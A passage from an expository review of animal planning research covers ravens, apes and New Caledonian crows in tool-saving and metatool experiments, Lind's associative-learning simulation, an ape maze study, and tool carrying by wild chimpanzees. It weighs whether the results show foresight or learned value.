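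Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons to think the ravens were planning. First, the birds chose correctly on their first trial in both tasks, eight first trials in all, so they had not learned to do so during the test. They also did better than four-year-olds in a comparable experiment by Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf. Second, the ravens took the food about a quarter of the time when they faced a 15-minute wait, but never when there was no wait. If they valued the stone only for itself, the wait should have made no difference.

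### A bottle cap can become valuable in itself

Before its first test trial, a raven had already earned food with the cap 35 times. Conditioned reinforcement could have made caps attractive, and the tray in the first test held nothing else worth having. Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf questioned the raven results in 2017. Conditioned reinforcement is one of the main objections to spoon tests in general.

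A study of children shows why choosing a useful object may not be evidence of foresight. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes how the children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they valued, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, even though they could remember the problem. If the useful object had been the only attractive one, they might well have appeared to plan.

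Johan Lind turned this objection into a simulation in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). His simulated animals learn from experience but cannot imagine a future event. They store two kinds of value:

- v is the value of doing a particular thing in a particular situation, such as picking up the stone when it is on the tray.
- w is the learned value of an object or situation in itself, such as the stone.

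Whenever an action takes the animal from one situation to the next, both values move towards the value of what came next:

Δv = α × (u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ and w′ are the inborn and learned values of the next situation. The inborn value is high for food and zero for a stone. The learning rate α sets how much the values change at each update. Lind set α to 0.2, gave the best food a value of 6, and started every v at 1. The calculation below starts every w at 0 and leaves out his small penalty for each action.

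In its first training trial, the raven picks up the stone and arrives at the box. Being at the box has no learned value yet, so the value of picking up the stone changes by 0.2 × (0 + 0 − 1) = −0.2, from 1 to 0.8. The raven then drops the stone in and gets food, and the learned value of being at the box rises by 0.2 × (6 + 0 − 0) = 1.2.

On the second trial, picking up the stone leads to a situation worth 1.2. The stone's value rises from 0 by 0.2 × (0 + 1.2 − 0) = 0.24. The value of picking it up starts to recover, rising by 0.2 × (0 + 1.2 − 0.8) = 0.08 to 0.88. If every trial ends in food, picking up the stone is worth about 3.1 after eight trials and almost 6 after 35, the number of trials the ravens had with the cap. If an object is useless, five failed attempts with it reduce the value of picking it up from 1 to 0.33.

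A final equation turns these values into choices:

Probability of an action = e^(βv) ÷ (the sum of e^(βv) for all the available actions)

A higher β makes the animal more likely to take the best option. With Lind's setting of 1, a simulated raven facing one useful and three useless objects would choose the stone 85% of the time after eight training trials, and the cap 99% of the time after 35. The real ravens chose the stone 89% of the time and the cap 99% of the time. On these figures, a group of ravens with no foresight would have about an even chance of getting all eight first trials right. The perfect first trials are therefore strong evidence that the ravens weren't guessing, but hardly any evidence that they weren't relying on learned value.

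### How far the simulation gets

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each of two studies, Mulcahy and Call's on apes and Kabadayi and Osvath's on ravens. The simulated animals preferred the useful objects in both. They did better in the raven study because the ravens had received more training and, unlike the apes, had learned beforehand that the other objects were useless.

Like real ravens, the simulated ravens did better when they didn't have to wait. When there is a wait, taking the stone from the tray brings no food until the raven uses it later. Without a wait, every correct choice brings food at once, so performance rises to almost 100%. Better performance with a shorter wait therefore doesn't prove that a raven is thinking about when the reward will come.

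Lind also tried a simpler learner that had no w, so the tool itself could not acquire value. It never learned to choose the tool and increasingly took the small piece of food instead. Osvath argues, and Scarf and colleagues repeat, that associative learning should make apes *less* likely to choose the tool over time, because choosing it brings no immediate reward. This argument works against the simpler learner but not against one in which the tool itself acquires value.

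The fit was not perfect. The simulation underestimated how often ravens chose the stone. It also predicted that they would hardly ever take the small piece of food instead of the cap, but they did so on 15 of 56 trials. Lind had to guess how much the ravens liked each food because nobody had measured it, and assuming a smaller difference in preference might have improved the fit. The apes in Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment also brought the tool back less often than the simulated apes did.

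The model has more trouble explaining the chimpanzees that failed to save an object for trading. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, point out that these chimpanzees had often earned food with the object, so they should have collected it if they were just collecting whatever had brought the most reward. Something else must have affected their choice, but it need not have been foresight, since these animals failed the test. Osvath and Persson note that chimpanzees usually hand things over only when a person asks, so the object may have been attractive only when someone was there to trade with. Their own chimpanzees and orangutans did manage delayed trades, after only 5 to 14 training trials.

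Lind's paper concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning. Stockholm University went further in its press release, saying the study "rejects the idea" that ravens and apes plan as humans do.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Osvath and Kabadayi, replying to their critics in 2018, defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no natural predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens meet that definition. Anyone who thinks they are obviously not planning must have a stricter definition in mind, presumably one that requires a representation of the future event to guide the choice.

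### Changing which tool will be useful

In 2009, Suddendorf, Corballis and Collier-Baker had already suggested testing for this by giving an animal several tools that had all earned it food and varying which one it would need. Boeckle and colleagues did this with wild-caught New Caledonian crows, and registered their methods in advance so that they couldn't adjust the test to suit the results. The team included Nicola Clayton, whose work with jays had supported the claim that animals plan, as well as Suddendorf and Taylor, two of the three critics of the raven study.

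The crows learned to use a stick to get meat from a tube, a stone to release it from a platform box like Gruber's, and a hook to work a food dispenser. Each trial then had three stages:

1. The crow saw one apparatus, with food inside, for a minute. It then moved to the next compartment and could no longer see the apparatus.
2. Five minutes later, it could choose one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple.
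3. Ten minutes after that, the door opened and the crow could take its chosen object to the apparatus.

The crows learned this routine with the tube alone, so the stick was the only tool that got them food. To prevent them from always choosing the stick, the researchers sometimes put apple in the tube and meat among the five objects, which made taking the meat at once the best choice. In the test itself, the crows saw either the platform box or the dispenser, neither of which had been part of the routine. The two alternated for ten trials.

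Neptune chose the right tool nine times, Triton and Uranus seven times each, and Saturn three times. A crow choosing at random among five objects would get two right on average.

This is a good answer to the objection about value. A crow that took the tool with the best record would take the same one whichever apparatus it had seen. It would get none right if it always took the stick, which had brought the best rewards most recently, and exactly five right if it always took the stone or always took the hook. Three of the crows got more than five right, so the apparatus they had seen probably influenced their choices.

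Nine crows began the study. Three failed to learn the tools and two failed to learn the routine, which left four for the test. Such a small sample is weak evidence of how common the ability is, but a few birds with convincing scores would be enough to show that some crows have it. A bird guessing among five objects would have less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring seven or more. Boeckle and colleagues worried that the crows had learned to ignore the ball and the apple, so they recalculated with only three options, and the same three birds still beat chance.

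The results look weaker under a stricter comparison. A crow that had somehow also ruled out the stick, and was guessing between the stone and the hook, would get seven or more right about one time in six. Only Neptune's score is clearly better than that. Because the two apparatuses alternated, a crow could also have done well by avoiding the tool it had used last time. However, the crows had no obvious reason to rule out the stick, and they showed no sign of improving during the test.

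Even if the crows did choose according to the apparatus, they may not have been thinking ahead. In training, each crow had learned to associate the platform box with the stone. If it still remembered the box five minutes later, that memory could have made the stone attractive without the crow thinking about returning to the box. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out associative learning, though they think it unlikely given the delays and the new combinations. They propose removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that foresees the outcome should then take the apple, while one that only associates the box with the stone should still take the stone.

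*Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a later review, calls the debate on animal planning fierce and cites a paper by de Mahy and colleagues alongside the crow study. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) says in its introduction that whether animals can represent the future and deliberately plan for it is still an open debate.

The main researchers disagree less than they might seem to. Osvath holds that ravens plan across different kinds of task and do so about as well as apes. In Lund University's press release on the ravens, he said that their success requires self-control and several forms of memory working together. Clayton and Suddendorf both co-authored the crow paper, which concludes that crows can plan for a specific future use of a tool. But Suddendorf has long argued that mental time travel requires stricter evidence, including success on a single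 trial with a new problem, so that the animal cannot learn from repetition. The crow paper presents the birds as good candidates for such a test but does not claim that they have passed it. Redshaw, who was not part of the crow study, had argued jointly with Suddendorf and Taylor that the ravens' success did not establish flexible planning. Scarf and colleagues consider the single-trial rule unrealistic, since nobody can tell an ape what is about to happen.

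### Does the animal keep the tool only while it is useful?

Saving a tool shows anticipation but not subordination. Bräuer and Call came closer to testing subordination by varying how many tools apes needed. Twenty-five chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans could see an apparatus with eight tubes but couldn't reach into it yet. They had eight minutes to split soft wooden boards into sticks. Then the tubes opened for either 120 or 50 seconds, and an ape could use each stick to push out one grape before the ape lost the stick. In some trials all eight tubes contained a grape, in others only one did, and in the rest the grapes lay on a table where the apes would need no tools.

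The apes prepared sticks most often when there were eight grapes in the tubes, but they still made fewer than two per trial on average, and shortening the time for using them did not make them prepare more. Bräuer and Call suggest that anticipating how many tools they would need may have been too hard. But the apes could also make more sticks once the tubes were open, and the most skilful took only five to ten seconds over each. In the 50-second version, apes that had prepared sticks did not get significantly more grapes than those that hadn't, so there was little reason to prepare eight. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, found that children and adults also struggled to pick out the two tools they needed before they had started using either.

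Bräuer and Call argue that the apes cannot simply have been attracted to tools, because they had to make the tools from boards that were useless whole. However, training had rewarded the apes for splitting boards, and the grapes were in view the whole time, so seeing grapes in the tubes might have been enough to prompt the splitting. The evidence that the apes made tools only when they needed them is also mixed. According to the results section, apes in the 50-second version prepared sticks more often when the grapes were on the table than when a single grape was in a tube.

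The clearest case is Riau, an orangutan at Singapore Zoo. Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, accepts that associative learning might explain the results of earlier ape studies, and notes that none of those apes did anything to keep their tools safe. Riau raked in fruit with a long, heavy stick, and he began, without training, to keep it safe between uses by wedging it into a gap in his fence.

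Mulcahy then showed Riau a container of fruit and put two pieces at a time out of his reach, with a one-minute wait after each pair. After the last pair, Riau could see that the container was empty. He hung up the stick 59 of the 60 times when more fruit was to come, but only 1 of the 12 times when there was none left. He never hung up a small, light stick.

Riau looked after the same stick only while it still had a use, so a fixed liking for it cannot explain his behaviour. But he may have learned that an empty container means no more fruit, which would produce the same behaviour without foresight. This evidence also comes from a single animal, who never had to wait for more than a minute.

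## When one tool is needed to get another, does the final goal guide each step?

An animal that saves a tool has only one intermediate step to keep track of. In a *metatool task* it has at least two, because it must use one tool to get another before it can get the food. Experimenters can change the food, the tools or the distances and see whether the animal's earliest choices change too.

Julia, a young chimpanzee whom Rensch and Döhl studied in the 1960s, mastered one of the longest sequences of this kind. According to *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes* (Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call, 2012), she faced up to five locked, transparent boxes at once. She had to see what kind of key would open a box, find that key inside another locked box, see what kind of key that box needed, and so on. The sensible way is to work back from the box she ultimately wants to open to a key she can use now.

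Julia had gone through several phases of training and might not have succeeded without them. Training could have taught her a general routine of looking at a lock, finding the matching key, and then looking at the lock on the box that holds that key. Each step would prompt the next, much as in chaining. But the routine would begin from the final box, so the goal would still determine which key she used first.

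Völter and Call describe another of Julia's achievements in *Younger apes and human children plan their moves in a maze task*. She used a magnet to move a metal ring through a maze under a clear panel. She couldn't take back her first move, because the ring started on a raised spot and dropped into one of two arms. She learned to wait for up to 75 seconds while she traced the path to the exit. After 2,215 trials, she did about as well as biology students who were new to the task. So a chimpanzee can learn to check a whole route before setting out, but we can't infer much from this about what an untrained one would do.

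### Crows and apes on the same task

Wimpenny and colleagues designed a metatool task for New Caledonian crows, and Martin-Ordas and colleagues built a larger version for eight chimpanzees, four orangutans and three bonobos. The animal starts with two short sticks, only one of which is long enough to be useful. Four longer sticks of different lengths lie out of reach, away from the food, so the animal can't measure a stick against the distance before fetching it. The experimenters randomize the order of the conditions, so the best first move varies from trial to trial.

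| Situation | Best course of action | Apes' average success |
|---|---|---|
| Food near | Use the better stick in hand | 100% |
| Food at a middle distance | Fetch any of the four sticks and use it | 80% |
| Food far away | Fetch the longest stick and use it | 73% |
| Food far away, longest stick pushed back | Fetch the second-longest stick, use it to fetch the longest, then get the food | 64% |
| No food | Fetch nothing | Not applicable |

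The averages don't show how much the apes differed. Three of the fifteen almost never fetched a stick. Of the other twelve, eleven solved both two-stick conditions on their first attempt, without training on the steps. Four also solved the three-stick condition on their first attempt, though this is less impressive because three of them had already done a harder experiment with the same sticks.

Practice made a big difference for the crows. In a first version of the task, which used clear plastic tubes, three crows had already pulled sticks out of the tubes with their beaks and three had not. All three practised birds used one stick to fetch another as soon as they needed to. One of them, Betty, got the food on all twelve of her trials, three of which required three sticks. In their first set of trials, the unpractised birds never got the food when they needed more than one stick. Barry learned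 to do it later, but Kenny still hadn't after 77 more trials. Kenny may just have been ignoring the tubes, since he left the sticks alone even when they stuck out of the ends.

Pierre, another of the practised birds, completed the three-stick problem without the middle stick on two trials. Each time, he failed to fetch a stick with the one provided, left the room and came back with a longer twig. He used the twig to fetch the longest stick and then got the food. An animal that treats the middle stick as a subgoal should be willing to skip it, although two trials by one bird are weak evidence.

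In a second version, Wimpenny and colleagues replaced the tubes with wire-mesh frames and tested Pierre, Uék and a newcomer called Corbeau. The birds had found food and stones in the frames beforehand, but never sticks. Corbeau still used one stick to pull out another the first time he needed to. All three birds solved some of the three-stick trials, and they improved with practice: Corbeau's success rate rose from 30% to 69%, Pierre's from 70% to 100% and Uék's from 40% to 62%. But only one three-stick trial, by Uék, was free of errors.

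Martin-Ordas and colleagues conclude that apes solved the problems faster. They report that the crows first succeeded with food at the middle distance on their fourth trial and with distant food on their fifth, while the apes succeeded on their first. However, the crows' figures include every trial that required fetching a stick, whatever the distance, while the apes' trials are numbered separately for each condition. Each block contained every condition once, so the crow Corbeau's fourth such trial was only his second with food at the middle distance. The remaining difference is small and based on three crows. In the three-stick condition, the crows' success rates in their first block were on either side of the apes' average.

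### Why take the longest stick?

In this layout the apes preferred the longest stick they could easily reach, even when a shorter one would have worked. Among the crows, Uék also used long sticks wherever the food was, Pierre used longer sticks only when the food was far away, and Corbeau chose more or less at random until his last block of trials. Even Pierre and Uék often picked a stick that was too short. After the first version of the task, Wimpenny and colleagues remarked that the birds seemed to know when to fetch another tool, but not which one.

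In most conditions the four sticks lay side by side, so the longest was no harder to fetch than the others, and it always reached the food. An ape that cared only about the food would have little reason to choose a different one. A preference for the longest stick is therefore weak evidence that the ape has come to like long sticks for themselves.

Martin-Ordas and colleagues therefore made the longest stick harder to get by staggering the four sticks. The ape could reach only the 25 cm stick with its starting 20 cm stick. It then needed the 25 cm stick to fetch the 35 cm stick, and so on up to 55 cm. Getting food from the farthest position now took five sticks. The table gives the average length of the fetched stick that the apes first used on the food.

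| Position of the food | Shortest stick that reaches it | Sticks side by side | Sticks staggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 20 cm, already in hand | 43 cm | 33 cm |
| Middle | 25 cm | 51 cm | 34 cm |
| Far | 45 cm | Not used | 42 cm |
| Farthest | 55 cm | 52 cm | 45 cm |

The apes fetched longer sticks when the food was farther away. If they had wanted long sticks for their own sake, they should have kept going to the longest, or given up at the same point every time because of the effort. Getting each stick took the same effort wherever the food lay, so effort alone can't explain the difference. This is good evidence of subordination, because the apes dropped a subgoal they had previously pursued when it was no longer worth the effort.

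The apes were not precise, though. With the food at its farthest, they first tried the 45 cm stick about as often as the 55 cm one, although only the longer stick would reach. They might have been following a simpler rule, such as trying the longest stick within easy reach and fetching the next one if it failed. Martin-Ordas and colleagues reject this rule because it predicts that apes needing a 45 cm stick would try the 35 cm stick first more often than they did. But in the study's statistical tests, the apes showed no reliable preference between the sticks they used most. The increase in average stick length is better supported than any claim about which stick the apes were aiming for.

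Success also remained fairly high as the sequences got longer. The fifteen apes averaged 63% when the food required four sticks and 55% when it required five. Frodo, a chimpanzee that began with this experiment, used five sticks correctly the first time he needed to.

### Fetching tools when there is no food

Trials without food are the most direct test of whether the apes fetch a tool because they want the food. The apes still fetched sticks on 54% of these trials, compared with 80% when the food was at the middle distance and they needed one. They also fetched a stick on 53% of trials when they could have reached the food with the one in hand.

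The apes poked a stick at the empty platform on only 4 of 135 trials, whereas all three crows probed the empty food frame at least once. The apes also fetched fewer sticks when they didn't need them, and Martin-Ordas and colleagues take both findings about the apes as evidence of goal-directed behaviour.

The evidence that the final goal guides behavior is stronger for the last step than for the first. When the platform was empty, the apes stopped reaching for food but often still fetched the tool. Balleine's rats showed a similar pattern, though they had to discover that they disliked the sugar, whereas the apes could see that there was no food.

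An animal may also fetch a stick for fun when there is no food around. Fetching took little effort, and a trial could last five minutes. In another condition, the experimenters replaced the sticks with corks or wooden bricks, and the apes fetched those on 50% of trials. The corks and bricks had never earned them food, so they can't have become attractive through reward. But food was in view on those trials, and the apes may have been trying anything to get it. Uék often carried the sticks she fetched to other parts of the aviary. Wimpenny and colleagues suggest that she wanted them as toys, or because sticks were useful to her elsewhere.

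An animal that fetches sticks when there is no food may still fetch them for food on other trials, but its success on ordinary trials makes each step look more dependent on the food than it is.

### Crows that couldn't see the next stage

A crow at the mesh frames can look back and forth between the sticks and the food, so what it sees at one stage can prompt the next action. In the experiments by Gruber and colleagues, a wooden shield blocked that view. A crow that started with a stick would find a stone in one tube and a decoy, another stick, in a second tube. Only the stone would release the meat from its platform box. In the mirror-image problem, the decoy was a second stone.

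The crows needed a lot of preparation for the main experiments. They first learned to choose between a stick and a stone for an apparatus that was out of sight, making 8 errors on average along the way. They then learned to do the same with the two tools in different compartments, making an average of 30.7 errors. The researchers think the birds would probably have failed the main experiments without this second stage.

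| Experiment | Problem | Crows that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stick gets stone, stone gets meat | 11 of 14 |
| 1 | Stone gets stick, stick gets meat | 4 of 14 |
| 2 | Both problems mixed with shortcut trials | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | Stick gets stone, with the decoy stone in the wrong apparatus | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | Stone gets stick, with the decoy stick in the wrong apparatus | 1 of 3 |

#### What it takes to pass by luck

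To pass, a crow had to get at least 16 trials right in a run of 20. If a crow guesses between two options, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Of these, 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 6,196 have at least 16 right answers, so the chance of passing on a given run of 20 is 6,196 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.006.

That figure applies to a crow that gets exactly 20 trials. A crow that gets more trials has more runs of 20 in which it could pass by luck. The chance that a guessing crow will pass at some point is about 3.5% in 40 trials, 6% in 60 and 14% in 120, the maximum number of trials in the second experiment.

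Luck is still a poor explanation for the group's results. In the second experiment, three of the eight crows passed within 40 trials. If all eight had been guessing, that would happen only about once in 500 repeats of the experiment. The odds may be even lower, because this estimate assumes that a guessing crow chose between two options, when it could also make a third kind of mistake by taking its first tool straight to the food.

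Learning is a bigger problem than luck, since a crow that gradually learns which choice is rewarded will also eventually get 16 out of 20 right. Passing late is therefore much weaker evidence of planning than passing early.

#### A perfect score that might not require the goal

Some birds did well from the start. In the first experiment, Saturn got all of the first 20 stick trials right and Triton got 16. These birds could not compare the apparatuses with the tool in hand, because the researchers stopped the trial and counted an error if a bird looked at one without using it. They had been more lenient with the six birds they tested a year earlier, so they reanalysed those results using only the trials on which a bird used the tool straight away. Aretha still got 12 of 14 right and Freddie 14 of 18.

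Saturn's score rules out guessing, but a crow could get a perfect score in the first experiment without thinking about the meat. It would only have to fetch whichever kind of tool, stick or stone, it didn't already have.

That rule fails in the second experiment's shortcut trials. The crow starts with a stone, the meat is in the platform box, and both other apparatuses contain sticks. A crow that fetches whatever it lacks would go for a stick instead of taking the stone directly to the meat. The researchers mixed these trials with the two kinds of metatool trial, so the crow also couldn't succeed by always going straight to the food.

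Neptune passed in 25 trials, Mars in 26, Triton in 39 and Mercury in 69. Neptune got her first shortcut trial right. Saturn, the bird with the perfect score, failed. Gruber and colleagues suggest that the crows found this experiment harder because they had to remember which kind of apparatus held the meat, as well as what the two tools were and where they lay. We would also expect a bird that had been relying on a simpler rule to fail, as Saturn did.

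The passing mark combined all three kinds of trial, which leaves some doubt about how well the crows handled the shortcuts. A run of 20 trials would include about six or seven shortcuts, so a crow that made no mistakes on the other trials could pass with only two or three shortcuts right.

#### The third experiment

In the third experiment, both apparatuses contained the same tool, but the crow's own tool could open only one of them. A crow with a stick had to take it to a tube containing a stone and ignore a platform box that also contained a stone. The three birds scored 18, 17 and 16 out of 20, and the researchers concluded that the birds had immediately used a kind of information in their planning that they had never needed before.

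A simpler explanation for their first move is habit from earlier training, which had taught the crows that sticks work in tubes and stones work in platform boxes. Only one apparatus in this problem was a tube, so a crow that always took sticks to tubes would choose correctly every time. It would have to remember where the tube was, but not what the stone was for. Habit can't fully explain the results, because it should also have worked in the mirror-image problem, where the birds did badly. But a general ability to plan should have worked there too. The researchers suggest that carrying a stone may have demanded more of the birds' attention, because wild crows use sticks but not stones.

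Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead with tools. Bastos and Taylor (2020) repeat that judgement in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, though Taylor also co-wrote the crow study. The second experiment comes closest to justifying the claim, but half the birds failed it. Every trial also included meat, so the researchers never tested whether a crow would leave the stone alone when there was none.

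### How far ahead can an ape look?

Völter and Call used a maze to measure how many steps ahead apes consider. They tested seven chimpanzees, two bonobos, two orangutans and a gorilla. The upright maze had three levels, with traps blocking some of the gaps. A food pellet sat on the top level, and the ape pushed it sideways with a finger until it fell through a gap to the next level. A partition below the top level meant that the first drop committed the ape to the left or right half of the maze.

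The researchers used 24 arrangements of the traps, so a fixed sequence of movements would not work. In some arrangements the ape could choose the correct half by looking only at the top level, while in others the crucial traps were one or two levels further down. The first choice in a new arrangement is the most informative, because the ape has not yet learned by trying that arrangement which moves fail.

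Nine apes under the age of 20 chose the correct half 65% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They beat chance even when they had to look two levels down. Völter and Call left three older apes out of this analysis after finding that those apes did no better than chance even when they didn't have to look ahead.

However, the wrong half always had two of the maze's three traps, so an ape could have chosen correctly by avoiding the half with more traps. In a second experiment with the seven most successful apes, the researchers added a fourth trap so that both halves had two. The apes chose the correct half 58% of the time. They still did better than chance when they had to look one level down, but not when they had to look two levels down. The evidence for planning two steps ahead therefore comes from the three-trap version, in which counting traps would have been enough.

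Twenty-four children aged about four and five did the three-trap version and chose the correct half 73% of the time. They did worse when the crucial traps were further away. The five-year-olds were right 91% of the time when only the top level mattered, but 60% when they had to look two levels down. At that distance, neither age group as a whole did reliably better than chance.

Unlike the children, the apes did worse when they had to push the pellet one way and then back. Völter and Call conclude that the apes could represent a series of subgoals but struggled to stop a movement they had been making. The children instead had difficulty shifting their attention from one subgoal to the next.

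The apes were about as likely as the children to repeat a mistake, though the researchers also cite the apes' repeated mistakes as evidence of a difference between the groups. When they had just failed and could make the same mistake again, apes did so 47% of the time and children 46%. The children repeated fewer mistakes overall because they made fewer in the first place. The effect of changing direction is better evidence for the difference.

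This matters for the metatool experiments because a wrong action late in a sequence doesn't always mean the animal has lost track of the goal. An ape can choose the correct half of the maze and then push the food into a trap because it can't stop its hand. Likewise, a crow that probes for food with a stick that's too short might know it needs a longer one.

Other experiments suggest that apes don't look very far ahead. Völter and Call describe one in which the chimpanzee Ai touched three numerals on a screen in ascending order. On some trials, the second and third numerals swapped places just after she touched the first. She became slower and made more errors, so she had probably already chosen her second touch. When other researchers swapped the third and fourth items, their chimpanzees did no worse, which suggests they had not yet planned that far. Tecwyn (2013) tested orangutans and bonobos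 with a box of rotating paddles and concluded that apes can plan step by step but not before they start acting.

### What chaining can explain

Chaining is a good explanation for how the practised crows behaved in the version with tubes. They had learned to take sticks out of tubes and to get food with sticks, and they could have joined the two habits as Epstein's pigeons did. Chaining also fits the crows' gradual improvement with three sticks. If sticks had become attractive through their association with food, that would explain some of the times the crows fetched sticks when there was no food.

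Corbeau's first success is harder to explain this way, because he had never pulled a stick from one of the frames. Wimpenny and colleagues argue that his behaviour leaves open the possibility of planning, though they accept that an adult bird may have learned parts of a task elsewhere. He used one stick to get another without practice, but he did not choose the right length until much later, which suggests that he learned to choose the length from experience.

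The apes' behaviour with the staggered sticks is also hard to explain as a simple chain. If each new stick merely triggered a reach for the next, the apes would have gone on to the longest stick every time. A more elaborate chain could include the food's distance among its triggers, but the ape would then have to learn a separate stopping point for each distance. Nine of the twelve apes that solved the four-stick condition did so the first time they faced it, so they had little opportunity to learn these stopping points, at least during the experiment.

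In the crow experiments with the shield, chaining could explain the behavior only if the chain included remembered cues. In the first experiment, the crows had often dropped a stone into the box with the meat as the last step of the stick problem. Remembering that the meat was in that box could prompt them to do the same on a shortcut trial, even the first one. The food would then guide the crow's first move, which is more than ordinary chaining allows, but the crow would not have to work out what the stone or the stick would lead to.

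The maze result is the hardest to explain by chaining, because the apes chose better than chance in arrangements they had not seen before. But the pellet they were moving was itself the food, so they never had to want an inedible object for the sake of something else. No one in these studies took the food away after an animal had started fetching a tool, so we still don't know whether a crow or an ape would abandon the tool halfway.

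## Are the tool sequences of wild chimpanzees organised in nested steps?

Wild chimpanzees have long tool tasks of their own, whereas in laboratory tool problems people design the task and usually teach some of its parts beforehand. In the Goualougo Triangle, a forest area in the Republic of Congo, chimpanzees use two tools to gather termites from underground nests. A chimpanzee pushes a stout woody stick into the soil to open a tunnel to the nest, then slides a thin plant stem down the tunnel and pulls it out with termites on it. Chimpanzees fray the tip of this fishing probe into a brush, which collects insects better than a smooth end.

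Opening the tunnel looks like a subgoal, because a tunnel without termites is useless to a chimpanzee. Researchers can rarely remove the food in the wild to see how the behaviour changes, so they have studied which tools chimpanzees carry to a site and the order in which the animals act.

### Which tools chimpanzees bring

In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) reviewed about 25 hours of camera recordings, collected over a year at termite nests, and noted where each tool came from. Some of the nests were above ground, where a chimpanzee needs only a finger or a twig, not a puncturing stick, to reopen an exit hole before it fishes. The table shows the adults' tools.

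| Tool | Brought to the nest | Made at the nest | Picked up at the nest | Taken from another chimpanzee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing probe | 120 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 143 |
| Puncturing stick | 4 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 21 |
| Twig for reopening holes | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 16 |

Adults brought most of their probes with them but few of their puncturing sticks, which makes sense given how long each tool lasts. A probe is fragile and usually lasts one visit. Chimpanzees make nearly all their probes from one or two kinds of herb, and at 4 of 37 nests the nearest suitable plants were more than 20 metres away. A puncturing stick can last for months, and chimpanzees leave it at the nest for next time. Almost any twig will reopen a hole, so chimpanzees have no reason to carry one.

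An animal that plans would behave this way, but so might one that learns from reward. If a stick is usually already at the nest, carrying another one there brings no extra termites, so the animal would never develop the habit of carrying sticks.

Bringing both tools is better evidence of preparing for later steps, because the probe is useless at an underground nest until the tunnel is open. Chimpanzees brought both tools seven times, always to underground nests. They never brought a puncturing stick without a probe, or to a nest above ground. Musgrave and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees were planning to visit a particular type of nest.

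All seven stick-carriers also brought a probe, but this could have happened by chance. Adults and adolescents brought 85% of their probes with them. If they carried a probe on 85% of visits, whether or not they also carried a stick, all seven stick-carriers would have a probe about one time in three (0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32). The absence of puncturing sticks at above-ground nests is more informative, although only eight sticks arrived at any nest during the year.

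The cameras also had a narrow view and seldom showed where a chimpanzee had picked its stem, so some may have seen the nest before looking for a tool. Musgrave and colleagues argue that this can't explain every case, because observers have followed chimpanzees carrying tools from one nest to another. At 21 of the 37 nests, the closest suitable plants also showed no sign of use, even though chimpanzees had recently fished there.

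Nut-cracking chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast provide stronger evidence that a later step influences an earlier one. According to Musgrave and colleagues, they prefer heavy hammers when the anvil is close and lighter ones when it is further away, even if they can't see the anvil. The chimpanzee must be responding to something it remembers about where it will use the hammer, because a general preference for good hammers would not produce this switch.

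Tool carrying is common in a newly described behaviour too. At Moyen-Bafing in Guinea, chimpanzees use sticks up to four metres long to fish algae out of pools. Wiltshire, Wessling and colleagues (2026), in *The Forms and Structures of Chimpanzee Algae Fishing*, found that adults arrived with a tool in 99 of 151 sessions, and with more than one in only two. They also carried the tool away after 66 of 152 sessions. They might have been saving it for another pool, or the stick might have become attractive through its association with food, as in the simulation in *What can associative learning do for planning?*

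### Steps that an ape can skip, repeat or insert

The psychologist Richard Byrne has long argued that apes organise tasks like these hierarchically. *Learning by imitation* (Byrne and Russon, 1998) made this claim about the learned behaviour of great apes in general. A much-discussed example is how mountain gorillas prepare nettles. *Labels, cognomes, and cyclic computation* describes how the gorilla finds a patch and collects leaf blades until it has enough. It strips stems, again until it has enough, and tears off the leaf stalks. Then it cleans the leaves, folds them and eats. The repeated steps matter to the argument because a fixed sequence of movements would not vary with the size of the handful.

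*Chimpanzees plan their tool use* (Byrne, Sanz and Morgan, 2013) applied the idea of nested steps to chimpanzees. *Nonadjacent dependencies and sequential structure of chimpanzee action* (Howard-Spink, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how flexibility is supposed to reveal such an organisation. A chimpanzee can skip the puncturing step if the termite mound already has a hole. It can also pause to adjust or swap a tool, then continue where it left off. Both should be difficult for an animal with one long memorised routine, whereas an animal with a short routine for each subgoal could drop or insert one without disturbing the rest.

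However, chaining can produce the same flexibility, because the animal's current situation triggers each action in a chain. A chimpanzee that finds an open hole is already in the situation that triggers fishing, so it skips the puncturing. A nut that is still whole triggers another strike. If the anvil wobbles, the chimpanzee turns it and is then back in the situation that triggers striking, with a hammer in its hand and a nut on the anvil. Skipped, repeated and inserted steps are therefore evidence only against the rigid kind of chain that Lashley criticised, in which each movement triggers the next.

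Another objection is that observers may be reading hierarchy into the behaviour. Howard-Spink and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to see hierarchical patterns in sequences that have none. How much flexibility an observer finds also depends on how finely they describe the behaviour. When Wiltshire and colleagues divided algae fishing into eight broad steps, the order never changed, because a chimpanzee has to retrieve algae before eating it, and only two of the steps were optional. When they recorded details such as grip and posture, they counted 1,468 different sequences in the same recordings.

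Byrne and Russon also thought apes could copy the hierarchical organisation of one another's actions, which would mean that they perceive it. The evidence for such copying has weakened. According to *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication*, gorillas with no experience of the technique for processing nettles later invented similar techniques on their own. Gorillas in the same group may therefore process nettles in similar ways because nettles sting and gorillas have similar hands. Even Byrne and Russon thought apes could plan to fewer hierarchical levels than humans can.

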